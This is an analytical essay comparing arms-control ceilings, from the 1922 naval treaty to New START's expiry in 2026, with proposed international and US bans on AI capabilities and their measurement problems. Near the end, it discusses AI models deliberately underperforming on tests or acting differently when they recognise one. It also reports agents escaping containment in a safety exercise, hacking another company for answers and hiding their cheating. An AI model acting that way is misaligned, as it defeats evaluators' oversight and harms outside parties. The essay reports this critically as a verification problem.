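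No single change to a fixed threshold can keep it up to date. There is a reason to raise it as companies spend more on training, because it covers a growing number of models, including many that are no longer among the best. But better algorithms also make models below the threshold more capable, which is a reason to lower it. *Training Compute Thresholds* discusses alternatives such as testing what models can do, estimating their risks directly, or adjusting the compute count for better algorithms. The Commission can use some of these methods without changing the threshold for everyone, because it has the power to designate individual models. However, it would first have to notice the model, and a developer that has stayed below 10^25 FLOP has little reason to draw attention to it.

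## When limits permit growth and when they stop it

Something grew below each of the eight limits or outside its scope, from treaty cruisers to redesigned AI chips. The table's last column rates the evidence that the limit increased this growth.

| Limit | Unit limited | Level against existing holdings | What grew | Mechanism | Evidence that the limit caused the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
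| Naval treaties, 1922–36 | Tonnage of battleships and carriers; size and guns of each cruiser | Below existing battleship fleets; above most existing cruisers | 10,000-ton cruisers | Headroom, some displacement, later entitlement | Moderate for the ships' size, weak for their number |
| Test ban, 1963 | Places where countries could test | Zero in the air, no limit underground | Underground tests | Displacement (Soviet Union), compensation (United States) | Moderate for the Soviet move underground, weak for the American total |
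| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | About equal | Warheads on each missile | Compensation, little sign of displacement | Weak |
| Vladivostok and SALT II, 1974–86 | Delivery vehicles and MIRVed missiles | Slightly above American forces, slightly below Soviet ones; well above both for MIRVs | Warheads and cruise-missile bombers | Headroom, with entitlement in Ford's speeches | Weak |
| Yield limit, 1974 | Size of each underground test | Below the largest tests, above most | Large tests before the deadline | A rush to finish | Moderate for the rush, weak afterwards |
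| Missile exports, 1987 | Range and payload of each missile sold | Below the Scud, above smaller missiles | Missiles with ranges of 280 or 290 km | Headroom, some displacement | Moderate for a few designs, weak for total sales |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nuclear weapons | Zero, which almost all non-nuclear members already had | Enrichment and plutonium | Displacement, entitlement | Weak |
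| AI chips and training compute, from 2022 | Chip performance and link speed; operations used in training | Below the best chips; near the largest training runs | Redesigned chips; ability gained per operation | Displacement (chips) | Strong for the chips' design, weak for everything else |

There is better evidence that limits affected what kinds of things people built, such as Nvidia's A800 and the Royal Navy's 8-inch cruisers. The evidence that limits affected how much people built is weak, except for the rush of large nuclear tests before March 1976.

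That rush fits none of the four mechanisms. A strict limit announced in advance can produce this kind of growth as easily as a lax one, and perhaps more easily, because the parties have more to finish before it takes effect.

Comparing a ceiling only with existing forces can also mislead. The SALT I freeze stopped no American launchers, even though it looks strict by that measure, and the 150-kiloton limit constrained weapon designers despite looking lax.

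### Myrdal's charge

Alva Myrdal, who led Sweden's disarmament policy from 1962 to 1973 and shared the 1982 Nobel Peace Prize, believed that the superpowers negotiated permissive limits because they wanted to keep building. In her 1976 book, *The Game of Disarmament: How the United States and Russia Run the Arms Race*, she accused both governments of conniving to sustain the buildup. Kirkus Reviews quotes her description of SALT I as "a mutually agreed continuation of the arms race". *New Roads to Disarmament*, a paper from 1967, had already presented many of the book's ideas.

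She charges that two governments can use an arms control treaty to protect their own weapons programmes. If neither will accept a limit on its own programme, they limit only what neither minds giving up. They announce the result as progress, and the voters and smaller countries that had been demanding disarmament lose some of their leverage. The arsenals can then grow without any cheating or careless drafting.

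American records released since Myrdal wrote support much of this. Nixon would not let Smith raise MIRVs in the first round of talks, and Kissinger set the Vladivostok limit to fit a minimum American programme. But the records show less collusion than her phrase implies. In 1970 each side proposed MIRV terms that would have hurt the other, and in 1974 Brezhnev offered a complete test ban that Kissinger dismissed. The two governments often ended up with permissive limits because each rejected the stricter limits the other proposed.

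Governments can continue an arms race without an agreement, so if arms control agreements made the buildup worse, they must have done more than permit it, perhaps by quieting opposition. The best example is the 1963 test ban, which addressed the public's main objection to testing.

### Signing what a state already meant to do

Downs and colleagues define a treaty's *depth* as how much it demands beyond existing plans, and they judged both SALT agreements shallow. By their count, SALT II would have let the number of land-based MIRVed missiles rise by 40 per cent by 1985. The two governments' 1979 declarations are consistent with this, since together they had 1,158 such missiles and the treaty allowed them 1,640. With the cruise missiles permitted on bombers, the total number of weapons could have risen by 50 to 70 per cent.

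They also offer a reason why governments choose shallow treaties. A deal can enforce itself only if a cheater loses at least as much from retaliation as it gains by cheating. In their example, two countries charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to reduce them. A reduction of 5 per cent will hold if the injured country responds to cheating by suspending the deal for two periods. Larger reductions make cheating more tempting and so require longer suspensions. Even the threat of permanent suspension cannot support a reduction of more than about 37 per cent. Governments unwilling to retaliate for long must therefore accept shallower treaties.

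The extreme case is a ceiling set above both sides' plans. Neither side gains anything by exceeding it, so both will comply without any threat of punishment, and their compliance is not evidence of whether the ceiling restrained them.

The same reasoning weakens the claim that ceilings cause buildups. If a government that plans to have 100 missiles negotiates a ceiling of 100 and builds up to it, the ceiling neither caused the new missiles nor prevented more. Myrdal's examples show that governments wrote their plans into treaties. They are good evidence of the governments' motives, but they do little to show that the treaties enlarged arsenals.

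The useful evidence comes from governments that changed their plans because of a limit. Some built or tested more, as when the laboratories hurried to finish their large tests. Others cut back: the naval powers scrapped unfinished battleships after 1922, Britain cancelled heavy cruisers in 1930, and Reagan retired a missile submarine in 1985 to stay within SALT II. Among these eight cases, the reductions are larger and better documented than the increases. Plans are imperfect evidence of what a government meant to build, because it may announce a weapon mainly to have something to trade away.

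Downs and colleagues also expect more cheating on demanding treaties if nobody enforces them. They point to the Washington naval treaty, which they call both the most ambitious arms control agreement and the one with the most compliance problems. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* displaced about 36,000 tons, although the treaty set a maximum of 33,000 for converted ships. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser were each 20 per cent larger than announced.

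But the navies obeyed the treaty's most demanding limit, the one on battleships, until it expired. They cheated on the weight of individual ships, which their rivals could not measure. So the difficulty of detecting violations explains which limits the navies obeyed at least as well as how strict each limit was.

### The Chayes reply

Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Antonia Handler Chayes, who taught public policy there, were more hopeful. In *On Compliance* (1993), they argued that states generally try to keep their agreements and that violations often result from vague wording or a lack of capacity. Downs and colleagues responded to this school of thought three years later, but the 1993 essay already contains an answer to them.

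The selection argument assumes that a state knows what it wants before negotiations begin. Chayes and Chayes replied that governments partly work this out while negotiating. An American position on arms control must pass through the State Department, the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs, the intelligence agencies and others, and each may have to reconsider its view. The negotiators then repeat the process with the other country. A treaty may therefore match a state's interests at signing partly because negotiating it changed those interests.

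Arms control talks may have changed Soviet policy on missile defence. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected an American proposal to limit missile defences, but five years later his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The Soviet Union may have learned from the talks that defences would encourage both sides to build more missiles, or it may simply have feared that the Americans would build better defences. Long discussion of the dangers of MIRVs, however, did not change Nixon's mind.

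Chayes and Chayes also thought that signing a treaty changes what happens later. Without the ABM Treaty, they wrote, the Soviet Union could have built a nationwide defence and expected a limited American response. Building one in violation of the treaty would have damaged relations with the United States across the board. On this view, a limit that matches current plans can still matter if those plans change. Downs and colleagues' two crude estimates would miss this effect because they start from the situation or the trend at the signing.

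A third part of the reply concerns weak first agreements, which Chayes and Chayes argued may be the beginning of "increasingly serious and concerted attention to the problem". Their main example, in the part of the essay reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2007), is the ozone layer. In 1985 governments promised only to cooperate on research and related matters. In 1987 they agreed to halve their use of ozone-depleting chemicals, and in 1990 to phase them out. Downs and colleagues answered that most of the reductions came before governments had ratified the 1987 agreement, and cited economists who thought the agreement recorded cuts that polluters were already willing to make.

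Arms limits have a mixed record of getting stricter. The naval powers closed the cruiser gap after eight years, but the complete test ban came 33 years after the partial one and is still not in force. The United States and the Soviet Union never lowered the 150-kiloton threshold. American officials closed the first gap in the chip rule after only a year because they didn't need anyone else's consent. They later loosened the rule, also without needing consent.

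Two passages in the essay fit the critics' case better than the essay's own. One is a footnote about the whaling convention. Its members fully complied with their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. The other is a remark by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes that with a line in the law "you intentionally may come as close to it as you can". The builders of treaty cruisers and 280-kilometre missiles intentionally came as close to their limits as they could.

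### Treaties that cut weapons or prevented them

Some limits did reduce weapons or stop countries from building them. The table gives the numbers for four treaties between Washington and Moscow: the ABM Treaty, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and the two Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties, START I and New START.

| Treaty and unit | Before | Limit for each side | After |
|---|---|---|---|
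| ABM, 1972: interceptors against long-range missiles | US 0; Soviet Union 64 | 200, reduced to 100 in 1974 | US 0 from 1976; Russia about 100 in the 1990s |
| INF, 1987: land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | US 846; Soviet Union 1,846 | 0 | 0 by mid-1991 |
| START I, 1991: delivery vehicles | US 2,246; Soviet Union 2,500 | 1,600 | US about 1,240; Russia about 1,140 (2001) |
| START I: warheads | US 10,563; Soviet Union 10,271 | 6,000 | US about 5,950; Russia about 5,520 (2001) |
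| New START, 2010: deployed delivery vehicles | US 882; Russia 521 | 700 | US 659; Russia 540 (2022) |
| New START: deployed warheads | US 1,800; Russia 1,537 | 1,550 | US 1,420; Russia 1,549 (2022) |

*The START figures are the governments' own declarations, under each treaty's counting rules.*

The ABM ceiling was higher than either country's existing force, and the Soviet Union later filled its allowance around Moscow. The treaty did prevent a nationwide defence. The United States had once planned a dozen sites, but it finished only one, in North Dakota, and closed it within months. Congress might have ended the programme even without the treaty, since it had survived in the Senate in 1969 only because of a tied vote. The United States left the treaty in 2002 and had deployed 44 long-range interceptors by 2017, fewer than half the number it could have kept in North Dakota. The treaty's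 numerical limit would not have constrained that deployment much, but its rules on location would have, because the new interceptors are in Alaska and California and are meant to defend the whole country.

The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Because the limit was zero, neither country could build up to it, and inspectors did not have to keep an exact count, since a single banned missile was a violation. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. However, the United States had begun deploying its newest missiles of this kind in Europe only in 1983, after Moscow rejected a ban on them, so the treaty partly reversed a recent buildup.

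START I set its limits well below existing forces. Downs and colleagues put the cuts at about 30 per cent for delivery vehicles and 40 per cent for warheads. By 2001 both countries had far fewer delivery vehicles than the treaty allowed, so that limit was no longer restraining them. But the United States was only about 50 warheads below the limit of 6,000. Congress was partly responsible. In the late 1990s it made START I levels a minimum for American forces by barring the government from going below them until a successor treaty took effect. It lifted the ban in 2001.

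### What the successful limits had in common

Setting a limit below existing stocks helps stop growth almost by definition, because a state that obeys it has to get rid of some weapons. This doesn't explain why governments accepted the limit. SALT II would have required the Soviet Union to remove more than 250 delivery vehicles, but the US Senate never approved it.

Banning a whole class of weapons or tests leaves no room for growth below a limit, but states can still turn to substitutes the ban doesn't cover. After 1963, for example, underground tests replaced tests in the air well enough. Russia later built ship-launched cruise missiles, which the INF Treaty did not cover. In 2014 the United States also accused Russia of testing a banned land-based cruise missile, the 9M729. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, and *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues,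 2026) reports that debris found in Ukraine early this year confirmed that Russia had used the missile in the war. A ban on a class works best if the parties have no good substitute or no longer want one.

START I closed the largest gap in SALT I by counting warheads, but it counted a bomber with only gravity bombs and short-range missiles as one warhead, however many it could carry. Neither START treaty required the two countries to destroy the warheads they took off their missiles. According to *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), about 1,770 of the roughly 3,700 warheads in the American military stockpile were deployed in February 2026. Most of the others are in storage, where the military can retrieve them.

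On-site inspection made it possible to check these counts and made lower limits less risky, since 100 hidden warheads matter more to a country with 1,500 than to one with 10,000. But inspection did not cause the cuts. The Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors for most of the Cold War, then accepted them under Mikhail Gorbachev, who also wanted fewer weapons.

This makes politics the most plausible main cause of the reductions. Downs and colleagues doubted that START I was as deep as its numbers suggest, because the Soviet Union collapsed within months of signing it. They argued that projecting the Soviet arsenal of the 1980s forward means predicting the behaviour of a political system that no longer existed. They compared this to crediting NATO with the difference between Germany's behaviour during and after the Second World War. The INF Treaty is better evidence that a treaty can matter,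 because the Soviet Union signed it four years before collapsing and had destroyed the missiles it banned by then.

Short-range nuclear weapons also declined, although no treaty limited their warheads. If ceilings had mainly shifted the competition elsewhere, these weapons should have multiplied. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush withdrew most American short-range weapons without a treaty, and Gorbachev responded with similar promises. Kristensen and colleagues report that American estimates of Russia's short-range warheads later fell from between 2,000 and 4,000 to between 1,000 and 2,000 over about 15 years, and an increase that the Pentagon predicted five years ago has not appeared. Some of the decline in the estimates may reflect better intelligence. Even so, the limited and unlimited weapons fell together, as one would expect if both governments wanted fewer.

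The treaties probably still contributed by making the cuts orderly and harder to reverse. A government that expects its rival to stay below a known number does not have to prepare for the worst case. Chayes and Chayes note that during the Cold War, Pentagon officials repeatedly gave this reason for supporting arms control.

### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving American and Russian long-range nuclear forces without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

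Critics had long argued that New START restrained only one side. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, writes that only the United States had to reduce the forces it had deployed in 2011. He quotes Alexei Arbatov, a former vice-chairman of the Russian parliament's defence committee, who called New START "essentially a treaty on limiting the American strategic forces". Russia was already 13 warheads below the ceiling in 2011, which supports Schneider's claim. But Russia's count then rose to nearly 1,800 in 2016, probably in part because new missiles arrived before old ones were retired. Russia had to get back under the ceiling by February 2018, when the limits took effect, and by then its count had fallen below 1,450.

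New START's inspections and data exchanges ended before its limits did. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States responded by withholding its own data. American officials nevertheless concluded that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. They thought Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it slightly at times. The ceiling therefore seems to have roughly held for three years without inspectors, although Russia could have broken it quickly.

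President Putin offered in September 2025 to keep observing the central limits for a year after the treaty expired. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* reports that Russian officials repeated the offer in 2026, provided the United States did the same. Washington rejected it, and an American official called the treaty a "bad deal". According to Kommersant, the two governments had no dialogue by August, and a Russian source saw no point in new proposals.

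The United States had reasons largely unrelated to Russia for wanting more weapons. In 2024 a White House official said that the growth of other countries' arsenals might require the United States to increase its own in the coming years, and China, which New START did not bind, was expanding its arsenal quickly. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, wanted to extend the limits for a year. In testimony quoted in The War Zone's *What the sunset of key U.S.-Russia nuclear deal could mean*, she assured senators that this would not interfere with American preparations against China and warned that Russia might otherwise begin a "rapid upload campaign". Like Kissinger in 1972, she recommended a limit partly because it would not interfere with American plans.

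*Uploading* means putting stored warheads back on existing missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists estimate how many each country could add:

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 more warheads, over several years | About 400 more |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 more, over many months | 200 to 300 more |
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons, within days or weeks for those stored at the bases | Hundreds, relatively quickly |

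If both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals might nearly double. The federation considers this highly unlikely. Fully loaded submarine missiles would give commanders fewer choices of target, and live weapons on bombers would be more exposed to accidents and terrorists. Congress took a smaller step in July 2025, when it provided $62 million to reopen missile tubes that the navy had disabled to comply with the treaty, with work to start after 1 March 2026.

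It is too early to tell how the two arsenals will change without a ceiling. The best public estimates of deployed warheads, about 1,770 for the United States in February and 1,796 for Russia in March, date from within weeks of the treaty's expiry, so they are more useful as a baseline than as evidence of its effects. They also count weapons stored at bomber bases, which the treaty did not, so totals above 1,550 do not show that either country has exceeded the old limit. Russia could have loaded its bombers by now, but Kristensen and colleagues expect that changing the warheads on its land-based missiles would take several years. Russia's weapons production is also slow. The military originally planned to deploy its new heavy missile, the Sarmat, in 2018, but the missile's first known successful test flight in four years came in May 2026.

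The limits have not disappeared completely, because Russia has said it intends to observe them for now. If it does, the first year will show more about the effect of a voluntary ceiling than about the effect of having none. If either country adds warheads, the cause could be China's buildup or the war in Ukraine rather than the loss of binding limits.

Talks on a replacement do not appear to be close. In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Because neither Washington nor Moscow is likely to admit inspectors soon, the Federation of American Scientists suggests an agreement that relies on satellites to count launchers and track bombers. This would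 be easier to negotiate but would have the same weakness as SALT I. Both sides could put stored warheads back on their missiles while satellites confirmed that neither had built more launchers.

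## What the cases imply for bans on AI capabilities

A capability-based prohibition bans AI systems that can do specified things or reach a specified level of ability. Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) that bills in the United States and Britain seek to ban *superintelligence*, which usually means AI that is much better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Such a ban works like an arms ceiling because it lets developers keep making their systems more capable until the systems reach the forbidden level.

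Supporters of bans on AI capabilities cite arms treaties mainly as proof that rivals can agree. The treaties also show how rivals build up weapons within the limits they agree to. No international ban on AI capabilities has been tried yet, so applying this record to AI means extrapolating from ships and missiles.

### Abilities, uses and inputs

Two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025. Its signatories want governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. The organizers define these as "specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviors" and leave scientists and diplomats to choose them. Their examples include bans on uses, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, and bans on abilities. One ability ban would stop anyone from developing systems "capable of replicating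 or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Another would prohibit only deploying systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, so a company could still build such a system and keep it in the laboratory.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories, now more than 71,000, want a ban on developing superintelligence to last until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the idea has "strong public buy-in". thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reproduces the preamble, which describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The proposed prohibition covers an ability, but the statement doesn't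 specify how to measure it.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose capping an input, computing power, instead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt development, possibly for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence.

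In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Their summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. When they unveiled the bill on 23 September, the first part of the definition covered a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti 2026). If that wording is exact, the sponsors raised their limit within three weeks so that the first part no longer covers AI that only matches human ability.

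The bill's second, much lower limit prohibits any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article hostile to the bill, the first of six such traits is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits, even inside a company. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules.

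| Proposal | What it would restrict | Kind of limit | Level against existing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Examples only | Uses and abilities | Not set |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Ability | Above |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and some research | Input | Below many leading models of 2025 |
| The Act's ban on superintelligence | AI that exceeds human ability or could disempower humanity | Ability | Above, by an uncertain margin |
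| The Act's ban on precursors | Six traits | Ability | Below, by the sponsors' own account |

### Headroom measured in months

Under the naval and missile treaties, headroom was a number of tons or launchers that a government still had to pay for. AI abilities have been growing fast enough that the headroom under a capability limit is easier to understand as time. If an ability now measures C and doubles every D months, it reaches a limit L after

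months left = D × log₂(L / C)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the present level and the limit.

METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November 2026, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours. It found that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose a treaty prohibited models with a time horizon above 160 hours, about a month of full-time work:

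3.6 × log₂(160 / 27) ≈ 3.6 × 2.57 ≈ 9.2 months

If the trend stayed steady, public models would reach the limit in about nine months, around August 2027. None of the four proposals uses time horizons to define its limit. The table shows the same calculation for other limits and for a slower trend.

| Limit on time horizon | Months left, doubling every 3.6 months | Months left, doubling every 7 months |
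|---|---|---|
| 54 hours | 3.6 | 7 |
| 160 hours | 9.2 | 18 |
| 320 hours | 12.8 | 25 |
| 2,000 hours (about a working year) | 22.4 | 43 |

Raising the limit on a model's time horizon from 160 to 320 hours would give developers less than four more months before they reached it. If the extra ability were harmless, a negotiator could therefore concede the higher limit with little delay in when it took effect. But an evaluator who underestimated a model's time horizon by half would notice almost four months late that the model had reached the limit.

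The trend may not stay steady. Reason cites another METR estimate from November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If the acceleration continues, the doubling time will shorten and every figure in the table will be too high. Companies may also have unreleased models with longer time horizons than the public ones.

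The headroom under a limit can disappear while governments negotiate. The Washington naval conference took about three months, less than one doubling at METR's rate. Turning the Vladivostok outline into SALT II took four and a half years, or 15 doublings at that rate, too many to extrapolate with confidence. If negotiators chose an AI limit at the start of talks that long, existing models would almost certainly exceed it by the end, and the negotiators would have to raise it or make companies give up systems they were already using.

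The precursor ban would leave no headroom if the Act's sponsors have described current AI correctly. In their September announcement, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, both of which are listed traits.

### Progress outside the limit

Scher and colleagues expect displacement and try to prevent it. They argue that limiting only computation or only algorithms would let progress continue through the other. Gerard Smith gave essentially the same warning about "permitted channels".

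The proposal to cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, close to Epoch AI's estimate. At that rate, if research continued, a run at the cap could achieve in about 15 months what takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP today, roughly the amount DeepSeek used for R1. The cap would prohibit another run of that size, but it would not prevent developers from training an equally capable model with less computation.

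Some progress comes in jumps. The *transformer*, the design behind current language models, reduced the computation needed about sevenfold, which Scher and colleagues equate to around two years of ordinary progress. They also worry about models that reason for longer after training, and about new kinds of AI that might need far less computation. For these reasons, they argue for restricting research as well as chips.

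A ban on uses restricts less than a ban on capabilities. If governments prohibit AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons, companies can still build systems capable of making that decision. A ban on uses may be enough when the danger comes from what a general or minister chooses to delegate. It offers less protection against a system that acts on its own, because the system can use its abilities without anyone's permission.

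Capability bans raise the same problem of latency as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A company forbidden to build superintelligence might assemble the chips, data and methods and leave out only the last stage of training. The sponsors' summary partly covers this by including any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. The precursor ban goes much further and is comparable to a Non-Proliferation Treaty that also banned enrichment.

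Development could also move to another country. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between only the United States and China might gain a couple of years before companies elsewhere did. France and China kept testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after 1963, but neither built a larger arsenal than the two superpowers had. If an outsider's AI became more capable than the members' own, the members would have a much stronger reason to abandon the ban.

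### Whether a line approves what lies below it

Alva Myrdal's complaint about permissive treaties is easy to apply to AI. If governments ban only superintelligence, companies can call everything short of it officially acceptable, and the ban may calm the fears that led to it. This objection is an inference from the arms cases.

Several criticisms of the Sanders-Casar bill make nearly the opposite complaint. ITIF (2026), a think tank that promotes technological innovation, warned that banning advances in AI would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific research and lower costs for families. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) thinks a temporary pause may be necessary and wants a federal AI agency, but opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence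 seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

The organizers of the red lines campaign present its modest aims as a strength. They call red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree" and say they would allow "safe innovation to continue". Governments could still add stricter rules, and the proposed red lines would build on existing laws and company commitments. But such a minimum may cover only what nobody minds giving up, which was Myrdal's complaint about arms control agreements.

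The Future of Life Institute openly favours some AI below the limit it supports. Its announcement of the Statement looked forward to AI tools that would support a "pro-human AI renaissance". An advocate could reasonably want those tools and still oppose superintelligence. But the Statement draws its only line at superintelligence, so a company could use the same language to describe a system just below that line.

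A ban on superintelligence is unlikely to cause much of the growth in AI capabilities below the limit. Companies are already improving their models as fast as they can and do not need a treaty to justify the expense. There is little evidence that the earlier limits enlarged arsenals, and AI companies seem even less likely than governments to need encouragement.

Losing public pressure is a more serious risk, as it was after the 1963 test ban. Thezvi cites the Statement's polling, in which 64 per cent agreed with the Statement's demand and 5 per cent supported the status quo. A law against superintelligence might satisfy many of the 64 per cent even if it restricted nothing that companies expected to build in the next several years. The poll came from the campaign and measured support for a principle, so it does not show how strict a law people would consider sufficient.

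Compensation would probably come during negotiations. To win their support for a treaty, a government might promise its military new AI programmes or its companies more data centres. Scher and colleagues suggest offering reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. This offer resembles the nuclear cooperation promised in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which several countries later treated as a right to enrich uranium.

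### Why abilities are harder to limit than weapons

Inspectors can count missiles, but they have to infer an AI system's abilities from tests. A successful test shows that the system can do the task, but a failure is harder to interpret because the testers may have given the system poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools.

The system may also perform worse on tests than it could, either because its developer trained it to fail certain ones or because it learned to behave differently when it recognizes a test. Japan and Italy were able to understate the weight of their cruisers because rivals could not weigh the ships. A company that wanted to sell a model just below a limit would have a similar motive to understate its capabilities, and a regulator would have even less to measure.

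Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked another company to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating and coordination. The agents were trying to complete the task rather than fail it deliberately, but the incident shows that evaluators cannot assume a system will take a test without interfering with it.

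The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys certain systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Independent testers would have less reason than a developer to want a low score, but they could still miss an ability that did not appear in the tests.

Developers may not know in advance whether a model will exceed a limit. A naval architect can deliberately design a 10,000-ton cruiser, but Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how much training produces particular dangerous abilities. A company could exceed a capability limit by accident and discover it months later. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem predicting nuclear yields and agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. Reason reports that the Sanders-Casar bill has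 criminal penalties for reckless as well as intentional violations. A cautious developer would therefore have to stop well short of the limit.

A trained model is also easy to copy. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could look at the wreckage of a missile to verify that it had been destroyed. The department proposed in the Act would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but deleting one copy of a file does not show that there are no others. Inspectors could look for the chips needed to run any remaining copies. Scher and colleagues warn that once a dangerous system exists, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, which would require more invasive inspections. They would therefore stop development before such a system exists.

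Private companies build most advanced AI, whereas navies and defence ministries ordered the ships and missiles in the earlier cases. This removes one check on building up to the limit. The American fleet stayed below its treaty limits for years because Congress would not pay for more ships, but no legislature has to approve a company's next training run. Investors may refuse to fund it, but they would decide based on its likely profit.

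On the other hand, a government can regulate its own companies without a treaty, as the United States did with chips, but it can also loosen those rules alone. An international agreement would make rules harder both to adopt and to loosen, and each government would have to police companies whose success it might see as a national advantage.

### Design choices and their costs

MIRI's cap on training and the Act's precursor ban would set limits below the level of existing AI, as the 1922 treaty did for battleships. The loss would grow with every useful system they prevented. If the sponsors are right about current models, the precursor ban would outlaw products that companies already sell. Cappelletti reports that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

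Scher and colleagues would reduce this drawback by prohibiting new training while letting people keep using existing models. The Washington treaty similarly stopped new battleships but let each navy keep part of its fleet. This approach also keeps the leading country from extending its lead. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI, since others could catch up to the cap. Some governments below the cap might treat reaching it as a goal, as supporters of the American navy did with treaty strength.

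The start date also matters, because companies can rush to finish work before a ban takes effect. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests took effect almost 21 months after it was signed, which gave the laboratories time to finish large tests. At METR's rate, AI time horizons would double almost six times in 21 months. A freeze that began at signing would prevent most of this rush, though companies could still hurry during the negotiations. It would also give regulators no time to prepare, and companies might have to abandon expensive training runs halfway through.

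Lowering the cap on a schedule would address the algorithmic progress that a fixed cap misses. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the cap on training compute would have to fall to a third of its level each year to keep the permitted level of ability constant. Starting from 10^24 FLOP, it would reach 10^22 after about four years, and Scher and colleagues initially want no monitoring below that level.

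The limit on unmonitored chips would have to shrink in the same way, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. By the end of the third year, a single H100 would exceed it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if the trend continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumer computers. They consider this morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

Unlike a promise to negotiate later, a schedule takes effect unless the parties agree to change it. Washington and Moscow never agreed to lower the 150-kiloton threshold. But a schedule can misjudge the pace of progress. The transformer alone would have offset almost two years of planned reductions, while slower progress would make the cap stricter than intended.

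Limits on substitutes could make such drastic tightening unnecessary. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into more capable general AI and limit medium-sized training runs to approved methods. An approved list bans any method it omits, unlike arms control treaties, which usually allow whatever they don't mention. A similar list for missiles would have made MIRVs illegal in the 1970s until the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to permit them.

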